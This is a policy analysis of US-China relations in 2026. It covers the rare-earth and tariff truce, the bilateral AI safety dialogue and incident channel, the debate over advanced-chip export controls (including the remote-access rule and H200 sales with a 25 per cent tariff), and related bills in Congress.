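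China's Commerce Ministry responded on 9 October by controlling more rare earths and more of the technology for processing them. It also said foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of the products' value. The United States had used a similar method to restrict chips made in Taiwan and South Korea. Applicants would have to tell Chinese officials about their products and customers, so the controls would give Beijing information about foreign companies as well as the power to cut off their supplies.

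Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff the next day. Negotiators worked out terms in Kuala Lumpur later that month, and on 30 October Trump and Xi settled the truce in South Korea. The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year and China suspended its October controls. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) went further, saying that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed mineral controls. But China had not agreed to repeal the licensing system it had introduced for seven rare earths in April 2025, which helps explain why the two governments were still discussing shortages a year later.

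The original suspensions were due to end around 10 November 2026. During the September talks, the two sides extended the truce by two months to allow more time for a larger deal, Bessent said in Business Standard's *China, US agree to $30 billion tariff cut, AI dialogue* (2026). Neither side has given up the measures it suspended, so each can bring them back if the talks fail.

The sequence supports Farrell and Newman's account, except that here both governments controlled a hub. Bloomberg judged that China's mineral controls helped make Washington back down. That is plausible, since the United States shelved a rule it had issued a month earlier. But China also withdrew its controls and faced a tariff threat, so the outcome does not show which side's pressure counted for more. The production shares suggest that China's power varies by mineral. An American company has almost nowhere else to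 buy newly produced gallium, while most of the world's antimony comes from mines outside China. Cutting off supplies also encourages customers to find or build alternatives, as both governments are now trying to do.

The truce had its first serious test in November 2026 with the US rule on remote access. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures. It could have retaliated simply by letting the gallium suspension lapse, but it extended the suspension. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch". Xi also had reasons at home to avoid a quarrel, with a Communist Party leadership congress due in 2027.

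### How AI safety joined the agenda

Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, had discussed AI separately from trade. In California in November 2023, they agreed to hold government talks on the risks of AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their written accounts of the meeting. It covered only that decision and provided no means of checking compliance.

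Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced more results on aircraft and beef than on AI. The White House's list of results included no AI agreement, and Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi concluded in an analysis listed on CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) that the meeting had revealed little progress on AI, cyber operations or export controls. Even on trade, the two governments published different lists, and Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes* (2026) described the result as a deal "about the need to keep dealing". The Chinese list included American promises to address the automatic detention of Chinese dairy and seafood products at the border.

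He Lifeng and Bessent agreed to establish an AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultation during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before and during Xi's state visit. Officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. China's Commerce Ministry described the AI consensus as "part of the outcomes of this round of talks" (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). It announced the dialogue as one of ten results, which also covered tariffs, coal, finance and flights.

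This arrangement gave AI talks regular access to two officials whom their presidents trusted with the truce, but it also meant that trade disputes could disrupt the talks. The published results do not make the dialogue conditional on tariffs, chips or minerals, so there is no formal issue linkage (making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another). Still, the same few people have to find time and goodwill for all of these subjects.

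At the White House, Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the direct channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The Chinese Foreign Ministry also reported that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, separate from the AI channel, as soon as possible.

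Neither Trump nor Xi announced any limit on what companies in his country could build. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to China, which he thought was at least a year behind (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi, in his speech at the White House, called for AI to remain under human control.

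### Two accounts of the same agreements

In September the two governments described the AI agreement in almost the same words. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Their accounts differed more after Shenzhen, when the American account of AI came mainly from remarks by Trump and Bessent.

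| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose (September) | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session (September) | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents (September) | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Rare earths (September) | Work continues on US concerns about shortages | Not mentioned |
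| AI safety in general (November) | At least minimal safeguards would be good | The two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Military AI (November) | Humans must take part in major military operations | Not mentioned |
| Chip controls (November) | Limits stay, with older chips possible later | Not mentioned |

The difference in names is minor, but it casts doubt on the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry kept using "artificial intelligence" in its own text. The two governments agree on holding talks but disagree about what the talks should lead to. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, presented the dialogue as a step towards global rules, with the United Nations in a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Trump told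 the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The difference between the two governments' accounts of military AI matters more. Bessent, who sat beside Trump at the start of the Shenzhen meeting, told CNBC the next day that the agreement on human involvement in military decisions was one of the trip's main achievements. China's account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), repeated Xi's call for human control of AI but did not mention armed forces. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

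Bessent's account deserves some weight because he took part in the visit and made a specific claim in public. But he described the agreement in two ways. He said first that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broader version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the narrower one might not. He did not say in either version what a person must do to be involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy a loose version of the rule. The Shenzhen agreement covers far more decisions than the nuclear commitment of 2024 but is less well documented, since only one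 side has described it and nobody has published a text.

Trump's account was less precise than Bessent's. He said that he and Xi were both very interested in the technology but thought it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" is therefore an attitude Trump attributed to both men, and commits neither to a particular safeguard.

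Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that day after a three-way meeting. Putin said all three broadly agreed on the need to watch for security threats from AI, but the declaration did not cover the subject. Its four points were United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons, as summarised in Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026). It repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on nuclear risks.

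The SI Dialogue has met at least once. Some newspapers described the session planned for November as the first, but China's Commerce Ministry counts an exchange between He and Bessent during the September trade talks as the first session. There the two sides exchanged views, committed to meeting again and decided to set up the incident channel. The second session was due by the end of November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Guo Shan thought the chances of safety talks had probably fallen after allegations that Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. She told CNA that Chinese officials could see the Americans fighting among themselves and "don't really know who they can talk to". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before the truce expires.

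## The case for keeping China behind

The trade truce left the American chip controls in place, and many people in Washington want to keep them out of any larger deal. They include Republicans and Democrats in Congress, analysts at the conservative Heritage Foundation and at IFP, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They argue that compute limits what a developer can build, that the strongest models have military and cyber uses, and that a lead gives American developers time to make AI safe and gives American diplomats bargaining power.

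### From chips to bargaining power

A developer with fewer or slower chips trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer users, and China cannot yet make enough good chips of its own. Harding (2026) wrote in the Heritage paper *Xi Comes to Washington* that the United States was well ahead in both hardware and software. He cited analysts who estimated that Washington had 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that is no longer short of compute. If that estimate is right, export controls can only delay China's progress.

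Representative Bill Huizenga, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, said China was using American and allied chipmaking equipment to modernise its military, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The cyber tests of 2026 strengthened the military argument, since a government with more chips could run more AI-driven attacks at once. At Davos in January, Amodei compared selling H200s to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The comparison exaggerates, since chips, unlike warheads, also have civilian uses. Supporters of denial answer that the seller cannot tell which use the buyer intends.

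Amodei's main reason for wanting a lead is safety. He told Axios, in remarks reposted by Finviz, that the United States was years ahead in chips and that cutting off China's supply would provide "the time and the buffer" to deal with AI's dangers. A company with a comfortable lead has less reason to release a model before it finishes testing. The argument assumes that companies would spend the extra time on safety, and chip controls don't stop American developers from racing one another.

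Bessent has argued most directly that the American lead in AI gives Washington bargaining power. In Beijing on 14 May 2026, he told CNBC that Washington could have "wholesome discussions" with the Chinese on AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted that the same talks would take place if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He also wanted to write American practices and values into the safeguards and then "roll those out to the world" (AsiaOne, *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*). In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

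The timing of the talks partly supports Bessent, because Chinese officials became more worried about AI after Anthropic built a model they could not get. But the United States was also ahead in 2024, when its talks with China produced only the narrow commitment on nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware will not keep China from developing advanced AI on their own. If so, Beijing has less reason to make concessions to get them lifted.

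The value of a temporary lead also depends on how soon AI might surpass people at most tasks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the Trump administration's decision to allow more chip sales "nuts". Yet he and Tal Feldman wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in January that decisions about chip controls depend largely on whether superintelligence is near, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. If it is near, a two-year delay could decide who builds it first. If it is far off, China has time to develop its own chips, and American companies will have given up sales for a lead that does not last. AI's rapid gains in hacking and cryptography since January support Sullivan's conclusion but do not settle the question.

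### Where supporters disagree

Supporters of denial differ on which chips to withhold from China. IFP's *The H20 Problem* opposed selling even the H20, a weaker processor that Nvidia designed for China. Amodei objects to selling the H200, which the administration licenses. The main chip-sales bill in Congress focuses on the newer Blackwell generation.

Their aims differ too. In a June essay, Amodei discussed geopolitics alongside regulation, economic policy and civil liberties, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Members of Congress talk more about winning. "America, not China, should lead the world in AI," said Representative Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since Chinese developers compete with it for customers.

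The most important disagreement for diplomacy is over what to do with America's lead. Harding wants Trump to reject any agreement that weakens controls on chips or chipmaking equipment, and advises officials to be sceptical of AI safeguards that nobody can verify or enforce. Bessent sees the lead as a reason to negotiate. The two positions are compatible only while Washington can offer Beijing something other than chips.

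### From the 2022 controls to the Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. It also restricted goods for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories. Companies soon found ways around the controls, which BIS has been expanding ever since.

The original rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its H100 and sold the result as the H800. IFP found that Chinese companies could buy the H800 freely for nearly seven months before Washington blocked it by dropping the data-speed limit. Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon that become finished processors) from TSMC. In 2025 BIS responded with a rule requiring chip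 factories to check more closely whose designs they were making.

The Biden administration's most ambitious attempt came a week before it left office. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) presented the AI Diffusion Rule as a way to spread American AI while protecting national security. The rule divided the world into three tiers. Close allies faced few limits, and China was in the bottom tier with the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, each country in the middle tier received a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 high-end chips, which it could double through an agreement with Washington. The quotas would have limited how much computing power could accumulate in countries from which China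 might obtain it.

Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster noted that for the next 18 months, companies were unsure which parts still applied. In November 2026, BIS formally repealed most of the rule, including the tiers and the control on model weights, but kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

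### The remote-access rule

The regulation that repealed the Diffusion Rule also dealt with a newer way around the controls, which is to rent chips abroad. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, described a "shadow trade" in which Chinese developers rented American chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore (CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*). The regulation is meant to undermine their ability to train advanced models this way, according to the text quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

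A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that they are going to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. This applies to data centres anywhere in the world. It also applies if the customer is a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company, or comes from Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Dividing the limit by the H100's TPP gives the equivalent number of chips:

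12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 chips, which fits the newer B200, whose TPP is 36,000.

This is a small amount of compute by current standards. xAI's Colossus had about 300 times as many chips in mid-2025. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer outside the arms-embargoed countries buy 26.9 million TPP of chips a year under an exception for small orders. A government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, described that amount as well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. The new limit is less than half that amount, so it also applies to Chinese companies that rent chips to train smaller models or to run finished ones.

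An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips among several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together if a network lets them share work as a single pool. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a licence may be necessary even for a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer is training models for a Chinese company.

The seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are. It must obtain and keep records of the operator's checks, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before shipping, according to the National Law Review (2026). Under Holland & Knight's stricter reading of the rule, the seller in such cases is presumed to know of a restricted use.

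An operator that starts renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if its chips are already installed. Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS will decide case by case, so it could still approve some of this business. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows its users, provided the company files a report.

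BIS separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each month who received the chips, how many and where. The exemption applies only to this requirement, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but would need one to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies there.

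BIS also said that an older control had always covered chips bought on a Chinese company's behalf, or for a data centre where such a company used more than half of the compute remotely. It told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. Yet Tobin called the rental trade "technically legal", in line with BIS's own earlier advice, and Morrison Foerster called BIS's assertions "contestable". The rule still lets Chinese companies lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*.

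### Objections from Asia

South-East Asian governments responded cautiously because they want both American chips and Chinese customers. Malaysia has approved about $95 billion of investment related to data centres since 2021. Shares in two of its data-centre builders fell by nearly 20 per cent the day after the announcement, according to The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center boom, shares slump*. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, still told operators to comply.

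Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never entered the country. Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Wong offered to help American officials inspect companies, but said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Singapore's home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations into suspected chip diversion, despite repeated requests (The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

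The exemption for American companies puts local operators at a disadvantage, because they have to wait for licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. Lenders may also withhold loans until they know when the chips will arrive. Of the 8.4 gigawatts of power that data centres in Malaysia had contracted for by June, only about 30 per cent was linked to American companies, according to The Business Times' *'Chilling effect'*.

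Washington replies that it has to control the routes by which chips reach China. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said most reported cases of chips or compute reaching Chinese companies over the past two years had involved South-East Asia (CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*). When BIS reviews applications, it will also consider how effective each country's own export controls are, so governments can improve their companies' chances by strengthening those controls. But Washington has not explained publicly why it chose each of the five countries, and the cases in South-East Asia do not explain why it included Brazil.

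Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) says that the rule brings remote access into line with existing limits on shipping chips, and that the United States still wants other countries to adopt its technology for legitimate commercial purposes. The American position is consistent, because a company barred from buying a chip can do much the same work by renting one. But that position does not answer the complaint about jurisdiction, since the rule regulates business between companies that may both be outside the United States.

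Some of the rule's critics and supporters agree that American politics influenced its timing. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that the department issued it hastily under domestic pressure. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, attributed the rule to the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips. But the Commerce Department had drafted limits on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand in 2025, before the scandal, according to Bangkok Post's *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports*.

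### Putting the controls into law

Because BIS can change its rules quickly, supporters of denial in Congress want to fix some of them in law. In early December 2026, House and Senate leaders cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, described what they would do:

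| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limits remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts chipmaking equipment and presses allies to do the same |

Nvidia and other companies argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps impossible. Nvidia has since said it will require many of its cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can locate their processors, which weakens that objection.

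The MATCH Act would affect allies most. As introduced in April, it banned sales to China of immersion lithography machines. SMIC uses these machines, an older type than extreme ultraviolet machines, to make its 7-nanometre chips. The bill also named five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, to which officials would normally have to refuse licences. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington applied its own to their companies' products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

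The United States already bars its toolmakers from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may still do so. Negotiators softened a proposed ban on this servicing so that the two companies would need American permission instead. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. In July Beijing denounced the plan to put the three bills in the defence act as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

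If the MATCH Act passes, no president could lift its controls alone, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* pointed out. That would protect the controls from the kind of deal Harding fears, but it would also prevent Bessent from offering to relax them in return for Chinese concessions on safety. The AI Overwatch Act would leave more room for bargaining. Trump has suggested that he might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, and the act's minimum ban of 18 months would end before then.

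## The case for selling chips and making deals

Since the summer of 2025, the Trump administration and Nvidia have defended a policy of keeping the newest chips from China while selling it older or weaker ones for a payment. The three bills are partly a reaction to this policy. Its defenders also want the United States to stay ahead, but they think that is more likely if Chinese companies buy American chips than if they learn to do without them.

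### Why sell to a rival

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that Washington should sell the Chinese enough that their developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and software on which AI runs. Most developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which does not run on Huawei's chips, so a company that switches from Nvidia to Huawei has to rewrite and retest much of its code. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made a similar argument in January 2026, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

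David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, was more concerned that a ban would leave Huawei with the whole Chinese market, and with the income and experience to compete against Nvidia elsewhere. Jensen Huang has argued this for years. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He repeated the argument on 1 December, when House members questioned him in private for nearly 12 hours. An opinion article in The Business Times, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, called it the strongest argument against the China hawks.

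American chip sales can hurt Huawei only if Chinese companies are free to buy. Beijing has restricted purchases to help its own chipmakers, so Huawei has some protection whatever Washington does. In December 2025, days after Trump approved H200 sales, Sacks acknowledged to Bloomberg that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence.

Supporters also say that Chinese customers help pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. Recent experience supports this only modestly. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, PC Gamer's *Trump says that nobody 'other than the United States' should have Nvidia's* reported. Nvidia is still bringing out new chips, and is now selling Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. But it began work on Rubin before it lost the Chinese market, so the effects of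 a long absence might appear only later.

Finally, a government can trade an export licence for something it wants. In July 2025 Lutnick told Reuters that renewed sales of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, were part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. But in October Trump said he had told Xi that chip sales were between China and Nvidia, with Washington as "the arbitrator or the referee" (Evertiq's *Trump Xi meeting leaves Nvidia Blackwell chips off the table* (2025)). When he approved the H200 in December, he announced a payment to the US government and said Xi had "responded positively", but he named no Chinese concession.

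Nvidia has an obvious interest in all these arguments. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written for a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said the world's AI should be built on American technology and that America should always get the most advanced chips first. Senator Jim Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the Gain AI Act, a 2025 bill to give American buyers that priority. According to Eastland, Huang answered that he did not know the bill's details.

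### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the limits that BIS set in 2023, but in April 2025 the administration told the company that it needed a licence for the chip. In July the administration promised to grant licences. In August Trump confirmed that, in return, Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD would do the same for a comparable chip, the MI308. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down.

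Trump defended the deal by calling the H20 "obsolete". He also said he might allow a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by "30% to 50%", according to PC Gamer's *Trump says Nvidia's super duper advanced Blackwell AI chips might be*. The revenue arrangement was informal. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and approved the H200 for selected Chinese customers, with 25 per cent to go to the United States. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, almost seven times that of the H20. Trump said Biden had forced companies to spend billions of dollars on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. He also said the deal did not include Blackwell or Rubin (Lokmat Times, *US will allow NVIDIA to ship H200 products to approved customers*, 2025). Two weeks earlier, Lutnick had said the decision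 was up to the president (Williams, *Trump Says U.S. Will Permit Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

### The tests in the January rule

BIS turned the announcement into a regulation that took effect on 15 January 2026. An application to sell a chip to a user in China can avoid the presumption of denial only if the chip's TPP is less than 21,000 and its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can exchange data with its memory) is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

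| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| B200 with 30% taken off | 25,200 | 5,600 | No |
| B200 with 50% taken off | 18,000 | 4,000 | Yes |

The last two rows apply Trump's August 2025 idea to the B200. Nvidia would have to remove about 42 per cent of the chip's processing power to get under the TPP limit.

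Even then, a weakened Blackwell made only for China would fail the rule's limit on volume. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total that American customers have received for use in the United States since the product's launch. For a single model, this limits the number of chips in the same proportion, so if American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could have 500,000. The limit for a chip never sold to American customers would be zero, which rules out another China-only chip like the H800 or H20. The rule favours chips that Americans bought in large numbers before moving on to better ones.

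Before any shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory headquartered there must test it. The laboratory must have no stake in the buyer or seller, and it may test a sample from each batch. Its tests can confirm how fast a chip is but not what the customer will do with it.

The rule relies on customer screening for that. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use and describe how the buyer will prevent unauthorised physical and network access. It must also list any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. Much of this information has to come from the Chinese customer. BIS promises to check the exporter's claims routinely. In *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations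 Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), Mayer Brown expected the agency to receive at least $10 million to enforce restrictions on the use of advanced chips.

The easier review applies only to users in China and Macau. Exports to a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere still face a presumption of denial, even for an H200.

### How the 25 per cent works

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January rule covers only chips exported from the United States, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the country before sending them to China. On arrival they incur a 25 per cent tariff, which Trump proclaimed on 14 January under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds.

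The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts chips for large American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses. It also rules out the duty refunds that importers can often claim on goods they re-export. The tariff therefore falls on chips "not intended for use in the United States", according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026).

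The tariff covers two narrow bands of performance. The first runs from a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, and includes the H200. The second runs from 20,800 to 21,100, with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200, and includes the MI325X. The B200 is outside both bands, and the H100 is too because its memory is slower.

According to Mayer Brown, the tariff essentially carries out Trump's promise that the government would collect 25 per cent of H200 sales. That explanation fits the bands better than Trump's stated reason, which was that the United States relies too heavily on foreign chips, since it fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of those it needs. His reason does not explain why the tariff leaves out the B200, which also comes from Taiwan.

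The sales have brought in modest sums so far. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. If all of them had been H200s and Nvidia had paid the tariff on their full price, the US government would have received about $600 million.

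Another 600,000 or so H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November, while Huang was out of office, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

### Blackwell in two or three years

Administration officials have described a limit on chip sales to China that moves as Nvidia releases newer chips. In November 2025 Bessent called Blackwell the "crown jewel" but said Nvidia might sell it to China once it was "two, three, four down their chip stack", according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*. The H200 is now two generations behind Rubin. A year later, Trump used the same reasoning when he suggested selling Blackwell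 in two or three years. He called the H200 "semi-obsolete" and said Blackwell would be obsolete "in another year" (The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*). His term ends in January 2029, so most of the period he mentioned falls under his successor.

The limits in the January rule are fixed numbers, so BIS would have to raise both to admit the B200. Whether that would be safe depends on what the controls are for. BIS wrote that the rule's conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States. By that standard, selling older chips becomes safer as American companies move on to better ones. But if the danger is what an army or a hacking unit could do with a given amount of compute, a chip's age matters much less, because a B200 will be as fast in 2029 as it is today.

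### Exporting the American stack

The administration applies Lutnick's argument to friendlier countries through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025 to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. A ministry that runs its services on Nvidia chips and an American cloud has less reason to buy from Huawei. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and software for uses such as health care or farming. The government can offer loans, guarantees and diplomatic help for the proposals it chooses.

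These customers can buy chips that China cannot. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips to each of two companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The case for making buyers dependent on American chips is stronger here than in China, because neither country has a domestic chip company like Huawei to protect. But the program works only if buyers believe that American supplies are reliable, and the licence requirements that Washington imposed on five countries in November 2026 make that harder to believe.

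The United States also bargains over the chips it imports. In his January proclamation, Trump told Lutnick and Greer to negotiate semiconductor agreements with foreign governments, and he left open the possibility of much broader chip tariffs. Companies that invested in American chip production could receive relief from those tariffs.

### Can a security control have a price?

Critics see a contradiction in charging for a controlled chip. A payment to the US Treasury does not make an H200 less useful to the Chinese armed forces, and if the chip would not help them, the government has no security reason to restrict it. A government that earns money from licences also has a motive to approve more of them. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Senate Banking Committee's December hearing that the only people who disagreed with her about arming China were Huang and his "friends in the Trump administration",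 who stood to profit (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

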